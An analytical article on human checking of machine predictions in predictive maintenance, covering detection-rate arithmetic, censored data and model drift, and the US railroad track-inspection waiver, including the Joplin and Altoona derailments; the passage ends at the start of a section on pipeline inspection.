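# Human checking of machine predictions in safety-critical infrastructure: scheduled review, damage mitigation and maintenance

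## How machine predictions guide maintenance, and where people check them

Predictive maintenance uses measurements to estimate which parts of a machine or structure are deteriorating, so that crews can repair them before they fail. It is a form of condition-based maintenance, in which a measurement of a part's condition prompts the work. Railways, pipeline companies, water utilities and power plants use methods ranging from a simple limit on a temperature reading to software that learns from data. The older, simpler alternatives are corrective maintenance, in which a company repairs a part after it breaks, and scheduled maintenance, in which it inspects or replaces the part at fixed intervals, whatever its condition.

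*SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on estimating the remaining life of equipment, notes that maintenance at fixed intervals reduces surprise failures but wastes resources when crews replace parts early. A good prediction avoids some of that waste, but a bad one sends a crew to open up a sound part or leaves a failing part in service, so somebody has to find out which predictions are bad. This work is called validation, and it relies on a person's review or on physical evidence that a person gathers. It is a field verification when the person goes to the asset and measures, opens or excavates it. Companies differ widely in what people check, how often they check it, and who may act on the result.

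### From sensor to repair

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) presents software that turns train sensor readings into fault alarms, using data from the Porto metro in Portugal. The software filters random noise from the continuous stream of readings and summarises each recent stretch by its average, spread, quartiles and frequencies. A set of decision trees, which the software keeps updating, then classifies each new reading as normal or faulty. The software also produces text and charts showing which sensors behaved abnormally, so that maintenance staff can judge the alarm for themselves.

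Many predictive maintenance systems produce a score, and an engineer sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but also sends more crews to sound parts. When an alarm goes out, an analyst reviews the readings and the part's history, then either dismisses the alarm or passes it on for field verification. If nobody can reach the part soon, or the crew confirms a fault but has no spare, the operator can temporarily protect the equipment by running it slower, lowering the pressure or shutting it down. After the repair, the crew's record of what it found goes to the people who maintain the model, who use it in the next round of training.

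*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, about 2022) describes a system that advises engineers on worn gas-turbine parts. The software applies the company's repair manual to the defects it covers. For other defects, a decision tree suggests using the part as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. The engineers decide, and their corrections are used for retraining.

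The designers also made this system more cautious by having it recommend the most severe outcome whose probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 30%, it recommends scrapping a blade if the model gives a probability of 40% to "use as is", 22% to rework and 38% to scrap. This change cut the share of recommendations that were too mild from 8% to 5%, but lowered the F1 score by 0.5% (F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real faults). But the model learned from experts' past decisions. If those experts scrapped sound blades, the model learned to do the same, and the mistake wouldn't be discovered in use because scrapped blades never go back into a turbine.

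The word "prediction" can refer to fixed rules, statistical monitoring or machine learning, and one subsea machine illustrates all three. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. Water jets loosen the seabed, and a guide at the back of the vehicle pushes the cable down into it. The guide follows a fixed rule and retracts if the force on the cable exceeds a safety limit that an engineer chose. To mark harmful surges in past logs, the researchers looked for loads 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the average for a surrounding or preceding period. Statistical monitoring similarly compares a reading with the equipment's normal variation. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a simple form of machine learning, which estimates the probability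 of a surge up to three minutes ahead. Given one moment before a surge and one ordinary moment, it assigns the higher probability to the moment before the surge about 84% of the time.

These techniques need different checks. An engineer can read a fixed rule and judge whether its limit is sensible. For a statistical limit, the engineer also needs to check that the equipment was healthy during the baseline period, because a part that worsens slowly shifts its own average. A learned model needs testing against outcomes, even when its designers kept it simple enough to read, as in the cable study.

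### Who may act

The cable guide retracts automatically while operators aboard a ship control the vehicle. This is human supervision, in which the system acts and a person can intervene. The turbine-repair system has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve its output before anyone acts on it. Retracting the cable guide leaves the cable too shallow, and the crew may have to make an expensive second pass. Still, the time lost to a false retraction is a smaller harm than losing the cable, which can happen if the guide retracts too late. Lifting a protection by mistake puts the equipment back at risk, so an operator might reasonably let software impose a restriction but require a person to remove it.

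A supervisor's daily work matters more than what the arrangement is called. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance and compares ways of organising the work that came up in interviews and group discussions. In one version, everybody assumes that the alarms are real. The system schedules the repair, assigns staff and orders spare parts, and a supervisor approves each move to the next step. This formally keeps a human in the loop, but the supervisor handles alerts from a series of machines and, in the plant operators' view, lacks the knowledge that comes from working on any of them daily. Herrmann expects monotony and too much trust in the software, which researchers call automation bias.

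The data analysts at a pump manufacturer assumed that false alarms were common. In their workflow, an investigation can start with a sensor reading or with an operator who notices something odd. Somebody can then inspect the plant, and the staff start a repair, prepare for one or drop the matter, depending on how sure they are. When they understand why the machine-learning model flagged an unfamiliar pattern, they add a rule for it to their older rule-based software, where anyone can read it.

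In Herrmann's other case, managers worried that employees would tamper with the warning thresholds to avoid maintenance work, so they proposed letting only a few "key users" change them. Operators objected that the key users would not know the equipment. Both worries seem plausible, but Herrmann reports only what people said and proposed, with no counts of faults caught or missed under either arrangement.

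### The faults that raise no alarm

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters that operators are free to raise a concern unprompted. In an illustrative batch of 10,000 parts, 50 are faulty. A method flags 90% of the faulty parts (its detection rate, which inspection engineers call the probability of detection) and raises a false alarm on 2% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
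| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

A crew that checks all 244 alarms finds 45 faults, a precision of about 18%, so about four out of five visits are to sound parts. Precision is this low because faults are rare. If 500 of the parts were faulty, the same method would raise 640 alarms, and 450 of them would be real.

The five misses are the harder problem because they are among 9,756 parts that nobody has a reason to inspect. If the crew checks only alarms, its records will contain no misses, so a manager could use them to calculate the precision exactly but could not estimate the detection rate. Misses are found when parts fail or when somebody deliberately inspects parts that the method passed. With about one fault in every 1,950 of these parts, a small sample will probably contain none.

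Desk review does not reduce the number of faults left in service and can increase it. Suppose an analyst dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. The crew now visits about 80 parts instead of 244, and half of those visits find a fault. But the number of faults left in service roughly doubles, from 5 to between 9 and 10.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when faults are rare. The method in the table classifies 98% of the parts correctly, but a method that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%. The 99% accuracy that García-Méndez and colleagues report for the Porto data therefore means little on its own. Their F-measure of over 98% is more informative, because a method that never raises an alarm would score badly on it. However, they tested on recorded data, where the correct answer to every prediction was already known. In a working depot, someone has to inspect the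 equipment to find out whether a prediction was right.

### Warning time and repeated inspections

How often people need to check a part depends on how quickly it goes from faulty to broken. The warning time, which maintenance engineers call the P–F interval (for potential failure and functional failure), is the time between a fault becoming detectable and the part failing. It may be months for a slow crack, but it is only about 3.6 minutes on the cable-burying vehicle. The vehicle's forward tools run about 15 metres ahead of the cable guide, and at a typical 250 metres an hour, the guide takes that long to reach whatever the tools meet.

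The inspection interval has to be shorter than the warning time. Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination*, a maintenance trade article, gives half the warning time as the conventional interval, if the warning time is fairly consistent and this leaves a useful margin. With 60 days of warning, that means inspecting every 30 days, which gives two chances to find each fault. If each inspection detects 70% of faults, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

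That 9% is too low, partly because it counts a fault as caught even if the crew finds it the day before it fails. Suppose a repair takes ten days to arrange. The second pass falls between day 30 and day 60 of the warning time, so it comes too late a third of the time. The share of faults that nobody catches in time then rises to 16%.

The multiplication also assumes that the passes are independent, so that a fault which escaped the first pass is no harder to find on the second. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, supply data on this. They simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks in it, and five inspectors searched the images twice, about a week apart, at the same computer. In the authors' statistical model, each viewing has a crack depth Y that the inspector would just detect:

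Y = μ + τ + δ + γ + ε

An inspector finds a crack if it is at least as deep as Y. Here μ is the typical depth, 33.4 microns. The term τ varies from crack to crack (estimated standard deviation 14.85 microns), δ varies by inspector (4.12), γ is the difficulty a particular inspector has with a particular crack (0.78), and ε varies from viewing to viewing (2.09).

About 91% of the variance comes from the cracks themselves. A tight crack that sits a few degrees off the direction of the X-ray beam can lose all its contrast, and then even a careful viewer can't see it in the image. Viewing the image again can catch a crack missed through inattention, but not one that has lost its contrast.

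The paper's estimates can be used to calculate how often repeated inspections miss a crack, though this calculation does not appear in the paper. For cracks of a depth that inspectors find 70% of the time on average, two independent viewings would miss 9%. Under the fitted model, about 27% escape two viewings by the same inspector, and about 24% escape one viewing each by two different inspectors. These figures are rough because five inspectors are too few to estimate precisely how much inspectors differ, and because the simulated cracks did not grow between viewings, whereas a crack in service would. Monthly passes over a growing fault should miss fewer than 27%, by an amount that depends on how fast the fault grows. But it would be wrong to assume that passes are independent and conclude that eight weekly passes would miss fewer than one fault in 10,000.

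A different method adds more because it fails for different reasons. Imagine an ultrasonic probe that finds only half of these cracks, with misses that have nothing to do with the X-ray misses. One X-ray viewing and one pass of the probe would together leave 15% undetected, fewer than two X-ray viewings leave, although the probe is the poorer instrument. (Very small cracks are probably hard for both, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

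### What repair does to the evidence

Predictions become harder to validate once crews act on them. If a crew replaces a part because a model flagged it, nobody will learn when that part would have failed. It is worth having an engineer cut the old part open, but finding a crack does not settle whether the part would have lasted until the next inspection. A record of replacements with no failures could mean that the model flagged the failing parts, or that it flagged sound ones and nothing was going to fail anyway.

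Statisticians call such a lifetime censored because they know only that the part lasted at least that long. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) examines the consequences for a plant that replaces all its machines at once on a set date. If the analyst uses only the failures, the long-lived machines drop out of the sample, lifetimes look shorter than they are, and the plant replaces its machines too often. The remedy is to keep the censored records and use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses the machines still running at each age to calculate the chance of surviving it. According to *SurvCF(t)*, most maintenance data sets are heavily censored and contain few examples of equipment that ran to failure.

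Kaplan–Meier, the standard remedy, assumes that the reason for removing a part has nothing to do with its condition. Replacing parts by calendar date satisfies that assumption, but replacing them based on a prediction violates it, because crews deliberately remove the parts that look worst.

Crews can hide a risk from the data by working around it, even when they replace nothing. The experts whom Scaramuzza and Tamburri interviewed believed that driving the cable-burying vehicle faster causes load surges on the guide. The researchers found no consistent effect of speed in logs from 42 cables, and they list the belief as refuted. Their own discussion suggests a weaker reading, that crews speed up where the ground is easy or adjust the water jets beforehand, so "operator compensation can mask causal risk in observational logs". The logs show that acceleration is fairly harmless when experienced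 crews choose the moment. Software that treated speed as safe and advised crews to accelerate anywhere would remove the judgment that made speed look safe. The researchers kept speed out of their validated rules but retained it for further tests, which seems right. Their estimate that the model's advice would cut non-productive time by 11% needs the same caution, because they replayed the advice against old logs. They call the figure indicative until a live trial.

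### Why accuracy at launch does not last

Even a carefully measured detection rate becomes unreliable over time because of drift, which is gradual change in a sensor, a model or the asset. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that run alongside physical equipment, lists ageing equipment, degrading sensors, variable materials and new operating regimes among the causes of drift.

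Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, trained a neural network on January data from a 660 MW thermal power plant. The network predicted the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater, a heat exchanger that warms the air on its way to the boiler, and accounted for about 98% of the variation in the test data. The researchers had defined failure as a daily average error above twice the test error, three times in a row. The network met this definition between 7 and 10 April. Temperatures and the relationships between the variables had shifted since January. The researchers had also shortened the sampling interval from 10 minutes to 8 to see how this affected the network's predictions, so nobody can say how much of the failure came from the plant and how much from the change in data collection.

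A limit like this could serve as a fallback condition, a preset result at which the operator suspends the automated arrangement and brings back the earlier human checks. In this study, it triggered retraining on recent data instead. Retraining restores the fit, but if the recent data come from a preheater that is slowly clogging, the network may learn to treat clogging as normal, so someone has to inspect the preheater before retraining.

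This plant's instruments measure the pressure drop continuously, so the error showed up within days. Most fault prediction lacks that advantage. For a rare fault, people learn whether the prediction was right when a crew opens the part or the part breaks. If the detection rate for the 10,000 illustrative parts fell from 90% to 70%, crews would confirm 35 faults instead of 45, and 15 would go undetected instead of 5. A manager who sees only confirmed faults might well conclude that the equipment is in better shape than last year.

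It helps to test a model on new conditions before relying on it. Scaramuzza and Tamburri always trained on earlier cables and tested on the next one, then tried the method at a second wind farm with harder soil. They claim only that the method carries over, not the fitted values. Monitoring may detect a problem late because, as the review of digital twins notes, prediction error may rise only after conditions have changed. Drift can also affect just one part of the operating range. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses this case. For example, if a pump runs at full load for two weeks a year, its model could be useless during those weeks but still have acceptable average accuracy over the year, and a quarterly check might miss those weeks.

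## Railway track in the United States: monthly machine measurement and weekly human inspection

Track inspectors on American railroads do much of their work from a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with added wheels for running on rails. They watch the track and feel how it rides as they drive, and get out when something seems wrong. Federal rules dating from 1971 require two of these visual inspections a week on busier main lines. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the government's rail safety regulator, allowed railroads to drop one of the two if a machine measures the track at least once a month.

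The machine's software applies fixed rules, comparing each measurement with a limit in the federal track standards. Railroads, unions and regulators all want more of these measurements, but they disagree about whether the measurements make up for the lost human inspection visit.

### What a geometry system measures and misses

A track geometry measurement system records the position of the two rails with lasers, cameras and other sensors as a train carries it along. Railroads have used staffed inspection cars for this for decades, while the newer systems ride on freight trains without a crew of their own. In its letter granting the waiver, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) counts six kinds of measurement:

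- gauge, the distance between the rails
- profile, the ups and downs along each rail
- alignment, how far each rail strays sideways from its intended line
- crosslevel, the difference in height between the two rails
- warp, the change in crosslevel over a short distance, which twists a passing car
- limit speed, the highest permissible speed on a curve, given how sharp it is and how far the outer rail is raised

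Every stretch of track belongs to a class with its own speed limit, and the geometry standards are stricter for faster classes. Freight trains may run at 60 mph on Class 4 track, 40 on Class 3 and 25 on Class 2. If the rails have spread too far for Class 4 but not for Class 3, the railroad can keep the line open by slowing freight trains to 40 mph. The FRA calls the excess spread a defect. A defect that forces trains to slow to the limit for a track two or more classes lower is a multiclass drop defect.

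None of these measurements directly shows the state of the parts that hold the rails in place. A rotten tie may eventually let the rails spread, but an inspector can see the rot before that happens. In *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), lists ballast, fasteners, joints, crossties, drainage, switches and frogs (the castings that let a wheel cross another rail) among the things that a geometry system does not evaluate. The railroads' trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), accepts part of this, agreeing in its *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) that people are best at checking frogs, turnouts and vegetation.

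The union's web page on the waiver also claims that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects, and that only a human can detect the other 74%. Further down the page, BMWED describes the 74% as a share of the defects that inspectors found, which is a weaker claim because it excludes any defects they missed.

Inspectors sometimes miss defects. In February 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station after screws across nine consecutive ties had loosened, degraded or gone missing, letting the rail shift about 3.5 centimetres. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) reports the operator's finding that looking at a screw does not reliably show how firmly it holds. The operator measured the track's geometry only once a year, and the next test was not yet due.

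### From test programmes to a national waiver

The FRA began approving test programmes in 2018, and the Class I railroads (the largest freight companies) tried different combinations of machine runs and visual inspections. In January 2021 the agency gave BNSF Railway a waiver to extend its programme to more routes. In 2022 it refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver and then ended the remaining test programmes. It also refused to let BNSF expand further, and BNSF sued. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that refusal and sent the case back to the agency, according to a letter from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2023), whose leaders favoured the waivers.

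An FRA advisory committee took up the question in 2019. Its working group met 11 times but could not agree, and the committee closed the task in March 2024 without a recommendation. The FRA had concluded from the trials that autonomous geometry measurement had potential safety benefits. But several of the railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their trials did not test the effect of inspecting less often than the law requires.

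The Association of American Railroads petitioned for a national waiver in April 2025. The FRA granted part of the petition on 5 December, for five years.

| | Ordinary rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels over each main track | Every two weeks | Every month | Every two weeks |
| Machine run | Not required monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
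| Response to a multiclass drop defect | – | Within 48 hours | At once |
| Response to any other machine-found defect | – | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Return to the ordinary rule | – | After two months over a limit | The next week |

The second row matters on lines with several tracks, where an inspector may view one track while driving on another. The ordinary rule requires about 104 visual inspections a year, the railroads' plan would have required 24, and the waiver requires 52. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation described the waiver as making "only minor changes" to the human side of the work, which seems an understatement because the waiver halves the number of visual inspections.

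The effect of cutting inspections from twice a week to once a week depends on how long a fault is visible before it becomes dangerous. If inspectors can see a fault for five days beforehand, evenly spaced twice-weekly visits always include one in that period. With weekly visits, the chance is five in seven, or 71%. A monthly machine run would fall within the five days only about 17% of the time, even if the machine could measure that kind of fault. For a fault that takes three months to develop, the lost visit hardly matters. Nobody has published how many track faults develop quickly and how many develop slowly.

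### From a machine reading to a slower train

Under the waiver, a railroad must run the machine over all main track and sidings in the territory it has proposed, except crossovers and the diverging routes at switches. A person trained and qualified by the railroad then reviews the data and can discard erroneous readings, such as a spike in gauge at a frog, where the gap in the rail can cause a false measurement. Every other reading beyond the limit counts as a defect.

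The railroad must then protect trains from the defect, usually by slowing them down or repairing the track. It must also send somebody to verify every defect on site, and it must report the measurements to the FRA.

Both deadlines start when the reviewer validates the data. Suppose the machine passes over a defect at noon on Monday and the reviewer validates that data at noon on Wednesday. The railroad then has until noon on Thursday to slow the trains. By then, trains may have crossed the defect at full speed for three days. Even a multiclass drop defect would have gone unaddressed for two days. The FRA requires the review to happen "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but does not set a limit in hours. It notes that BNSF had no trouble meeting the same deadlines under its earlier waiver, but that record covers only the time after validation.

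Railroads could fix this simply by reporting when the machine passed, when the reviewer validated the reading and when the trains slowed down. The monthly reports must include the date of each machine run, but not specifically the other two times. But a general clause requires all the information needed to show compliance, so the agency could ask for those times.

The reviewer's dismissals also need checking. When the reviewer judges a reading to be an error, nobody has to visit the site, and the monthly report does not have to include the number of dismissals. Dismissing a real defect lets trains keep running over it at full speed. It also lowers the recorded defect rate, which the railroad must keep down to continue operating under the waiver. The FRA can demand the underlying data, so it could have its own staff review a sample of dismissed readings.

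CSX told the FRA that its machines had found 60 geometry defects in April 2026, before its waiver began. According to BMWED, railroad officials said that inspectors could not find 33% of the machine-found defects when they went to verify them. That implies a precision of about 67%, far better than the 18% in the earlier illustration with 10,000 parts. The true precision may be higher, because the machine measures track under the weight of a train, and a rail that moves under load can spring back before an inspector arrives with a hand gauge.

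### When the second weekly inspection returns

The waiver requires defects to stay at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and multiclass drop defects at or below 0.1. The railroad calculates both rates by the Saturday after a machine run. If either is too high, the railroad returns to two visual inspections a week, starting on the Sunday, until both rates are back within their limits. The railroads' proposal would have allowed a line to exceed a limit for two months, with only about four visual inspections, before the ordinary schedule returned.

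A railroad may not impose a blanket speed restriction just before a machine measurement run and lift it afterwards without doing any work. Doing so would lower the defect rate because the track limits are looser at lower speeds. The FRA encourages railroads to slow trains early when there is a real problem, but they must repair the track before lifting the restriction.

Averaging is harder to police. Each railroad sorts its subdivisions (named sections of line) into groups, and the limits apply to each group as a whole. Take a group with 1,000 miles of track, all tested once:

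| | Miles tested | Defects | Defects per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad stretch | 100 | 15 | 15.0 |
| Everything else | 900 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9 |

The group passes, so inspectors visit the bad stretch only once a week, although its defect rate is more than seven times the limit. The railroad must still deal with each of the 15 defects. But the ties, joints and drainage there are probably in worse condition too, and the second visit would have covered them.

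The limit for multiclass drop defects is equivalent to one per 1,000 miles, so the size of the group matters even more. Union Pacific proposed ten groups for about 2,198 track miles, an average of 220 miles each. If the machine covers a group of that size once in a month, a single multiclass drop defect produces a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 miles, and the second inspection is required again. BNSF divided about 23,900 track miles into two territories. A territory of average size could have about a dozen multiclass drop defects, and more than 230 defects in all, without exceeding either limit.

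BMWED criticises both railroads for using broad groups that can hide local problems. The criticism fits BNSF well, but Union Pacific's groups have nearly the opposite problem, because one bad reading can determine the result.

Running the machine more often also lowers the rate, because the limits apply per 100 miles *tested*. CSX's 60 defects in April came from 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. CSX planned to use the waiver on only a little over 4,500 track miles. If all the testing took place there, the machines covered each mile about six times, and the 60 defects amount to about 1.3 per 100 miles of track. A limit of 2.0 is therefore much looser for a railroad that tests six times a month than for one that tests once, although frequent testing is good for safety and a railroad should not lose the waiver for doing it.

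A worse weakness is that the fallback depends on the machine's own defect count. Suppose a group has 3.0 defects per 100 miles. A machine that detects 90% of them reports 2.7, and the second inspection resumes. If the sensors drift and detection falls to 60%, the machine reports 1.8 and the group passes.

The FRA can catch this by running its own geometry cars over the same lines and comparing results, and it can pause the waiver if the railroad's system proves inadequate. However, both steps are at the FRA's discretion. A fixed schedule of comparison runs, with a stated level of disagreement at which the waiver stops, would set a minimum standard for the machine's accuracy as well as for the condition of the track.

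### The first reports of 2026

Union Pacific's waiver took effect on 29 March 2026. BNSF's took effect in its southern territory on 5 April and was due to start in its northern territory on 5 July. According to BMWED, both railroads confirmed that they had cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver applied. CSX chose 1 July as its start date. In an opinion column for FreightWaves, the transportation lawyer Matthew Leffler lists CSX's equipment as nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-based system. The union estimated that nearly a third of all Class I track miles would be under the waiver from July.

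Railroads must report to the FRA every month, and the agency said it would publish the reports in the waiver's public docket. BMWED's letter of 10 June put the first month's totals at about 3,573 defects found by inspectors and 454 found by machines, a ratio of 7.9 to 1. The union's web page instead gives 2,560 and 157 for BNSF's southern territory and about 610 and 90 for Union Pacific, which add up to about 3,170 and 247, or nearly 13 to 1. BNSF's northern territory cannot explain the difference, because the union's baseline figure for that territory alone is 4,159 defects found by inspectors, more than the letter's whole total. Both sets of totals need to be checked against the railroads' own reports in the docket before they are used.

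Even a correct total would be a poor way to compare inspectors with machines, because they look for different things. The union's summary of the railroads' baseline data, from before the waiver took effect, makes this clear:

| | Found by inspectors: all defects | Found by inspectors: geometry defects | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
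| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

About 98% of the faults the inspectors found were unrelated to track geometry. The machines found more geometry faults than the inspectors did on all three railroads. The inspectors had more chances to find faults, since they passed over the track at least twice a week. On CSX they covered 56,989 miles in April, more than twice as many as the machines. The count doesn't measure danger, because a minor fault counts the same as one that could derail a train.

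In the baseline data for BNSF, inspectors found at least 42 multiclass drop defects in the track's geometry, and machines found only 10. These are severe faults of the kind that the machines measure. The inspectors may have found them first because they came more often, in which case halving their visits would delay some of these discoveries. They may also have been inspecting track that the machines had not yet covered. The date of the last machine run at each of the 42 places would help to settle this.

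The industry's figures are biased the other way. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2022), Norfolk Southern reported that machines had found almost all the geometry defects in its test programme. BMWED says the railroads' trade group has claimed that machines find 200 defects for every one that inspectors find. CSX's 60 to none would fit such a ratio for geometry, but BNSF's 719 to 156 is far below it. Neither figure covers ties, fasteners or switches.

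Other industry figures come from comparing track before and after a trial. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that geometry defect rates fell by 63% in a BNSF pilot and nearly fivefold in a Norfolk Southern test. These large improvements are a good reason to measure track more often and repair what the machine finds, but a railroad could achieve them while keeping the second visual inspection, as the union would like.

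To justify fewer human inspections, the railroads need evidence about the faults that machines do not measure. In its comment on the petition, Norfolk Southern (2025) cites FRA data showing that visual defects declined as its test programme went on. The track may have improved because inspectors had more time for difficult places, or inspectors may have found fewer faults because they inspected less often. Data on the number of faults found per inspection, and how serious each was when found, would help to distinguish these explanations.

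BMWED also goes further than its evidence, but in the other direction. It cites defects that inspectors found after a machine had passed over the same track, and concludes that the machines are not detecting defects earlier. Some of those defects must be of kinds that the machine cannot measure, and others may have developed after it passed. The machine missed a defect only if the geometry was already beyond the limit when it passed. The raw measurements would show whether it was, but the union says that both railroads supplied summaries instead. If that is right, its complaint about missing data is stronger than its argument from the defect counts.

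According to the union, more than 1,000 miles of BNSF track and more than 100 miles of Union Pacific track received no machine run in the first month. Untested miles do not affect the defect rates because they add neither defects nor distance to the calculation. The waiver requires railroads to report the gaps, but track automatically returns to two inspections a week only when a defect rate is too high. Extending this rule to any track that misses its monthly run would make sense.

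Three of Union Pacific's groups exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects, which should have restored the second inspection on those routes. In groups of that size, one defect each could have been enough to exceed the limit. The union also counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month, but it does not give their causes, and some causes, such as a broken axle or a crew error, would have no bearing on track inspection. The union says BNSF's first report contained no derailment data, although the waiver requires a monthly list.

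### The Joplin derailment

On 25 September 2021 an Amtrak passenger train derailed on a curve on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, and three passengers died. In *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, attributed the derailment to a combination of worn rail, vertical movement at a bolted joint, unstable ground and misaligned track.

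An inspector had driven over the curve two days earlier and recorded no defect. He was responsible for 126.8 miles of track that day, and he worked about 224 hours over 17 days that month. He knew the curve had been rougher to ride over since a crew installed bolted joints there in July. He pointed the joints out to a supervisor who was riding with him, but they did not stop to look. He had not walked the curve since the autumn of 2020. The investigators thought this was most likely because he had no time. If he had walked it recently, he would probably have noticed the track pumping up and down at the joints.

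Geometry cars also found no defects when they measured the area five times between 17 July and 1 September. Five days before the derailment, a locomotive passed with a vehicle/track interaction system, which senses jolts from the track, but the faults were still too small for it to detect. Video from passing trains suggests that the sideways shift in the rails developed on the day of the derailment. The shift was less than an inch until 1:42 p.m., and the train derailed at 3:56 p.m.

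The bad joints in the curve had been getting worse for weeks, and a person on foot could have found them. The final misalignment developed in only hours, too fast for weekly or twice-weekly visits or a monthly machine run to catch. Only equipment on the trains that passed that afternoon could have detected it in time.

The NTSB therefore wanted more machine measurement and more human inspection. It recommended monitoring equipment on all trains that use main tracks, and it found that the FRA's own oversight would benefit from walking inspections as well as automated ones. It wrote that automated systems "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

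It also recommended that a critical alert from a vehicle/track interaction system should automatically trigger an immediate speed restriction, which a person could lift only after somebody had walked the track and any necessary repairs were complete. With a warning time of a few hours, this makes more sense than the waiver's procedure, in which trains keep their speed until a reviewer has looked at the data. However, false alarms would slow some trains unnecessarily.

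The investigators also pointed out a problem that more frequent measurement would not fix. Federal standards set a separate limit for each condition, so several faults can each be within their limits and still be dangerous together. Years before Joplin, the NTSB had asked the FRA to set limits for combinations of conditions, and it repeated the request afterwards. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* counts three recommendations from the Joplin investigation among those the FRA has yet to carry out.

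Supporters of the waiver can reasonably argue that the twice-weekly rule helped to cause the inspector's problem, because the long drives he made to meet the legal minimum left him no time to walk. Fewer compulsory drives could free inspectors for the places that worry them, and Norfolk Southern says that railroads would use the time for specialised visual work. But the waiver does not require walking inspections in return or limit how much track a railroad may assign to one inspector, so a railroad could instead halve the visits and double each inspector's territory.

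### Altoona and the Secure Tracks Act

A series of derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, made the waiver a local political issue in 2026. Norfolk Southern trains derailed near the city on 6 February, 7 March, 11 August and 23 October. After the fourth derailment, the local congressman, John Joyce, asked the railroad why routine inspections had not identified the risk (Altoona Mirror, *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps*, 2026). A fifth train derailed in the city on 1 December. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026), this was the twentieth derailment on the company's tracks in the county since 2014.

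The union says that the line came under the waiver on 2 August. Two derailments followed within three months, but reduced inspection may not have caused them. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the August and October derailments happened under the arrangement that the union recommends. The first two derailments happened before the waiver applied there, and WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026) reports that the railroad attributed one to a mechanical fault and the other to the track. The Altoona derailments are therefore not evidence against weekly inspection, but they are a good reason to ask what the inspections there have been missing.

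It will take time to judge from derailment counts whether the waiver is safe. The NTSB counted 97 reportable derailments with track-related causes on American main tracks in 2021. If the waiver covers about a third of the network, and derailments are spread evenly, roughly 32 a year would happen on waiver track. An increase of one fifth would add about six, which is within the ordinary variation from year to year. An increase of that size might be detectable in five years of data but probably not in one, and the FRA plans to consider further cuts to visual inspection after the first year.

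Track geometry caused only 35 of the 97 derailments, and the rest had other track-related causes. Visual inspection would not have prevented all of the others, because an inspector cannot see a crack inside a rail. A sensible first-year review would focus mainly on the faults that only inspectors find and how far they had progressed when someone noticed them.

Congress could end the experiment before then. The Secure Tracks Act (H.R. 7784 in the House and S. 3987 in the Senate) has sponsors from both parties, and BMWED is campaigning for it. It would write the twice-weekly visual inspection into law and keep automated systems as a supplement unless someone clearly demonstrates that they are as safe as visual inspection. That is a fair standard, but meeting it would probably require reducing inspections somewhere and watching the results.

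The waiver permits such a trial but does not require it to be well designed, because railroads choose their own territory and need not keep any comparable track on the old inspection schedule. A better trial would run the machines every month on pairs of similar lines and keep the second visual inspection on only one line in each pair.

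## Pipelines: digging to check what inspection tools report

Most pipelines are underground, so an operator has to dig to see a defect, whereas a railroad can send somebody to look at a machine-found track defect within a day. Pipeline operators therefore rely on in-line inspection, in which a tool with sensors travels through the pipe and records the condition of the wall. They excavate only a small share of the places where the sensors detected something, and use what they find to judge how far to trust the tool's other reports.

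### From a signal to an excavation

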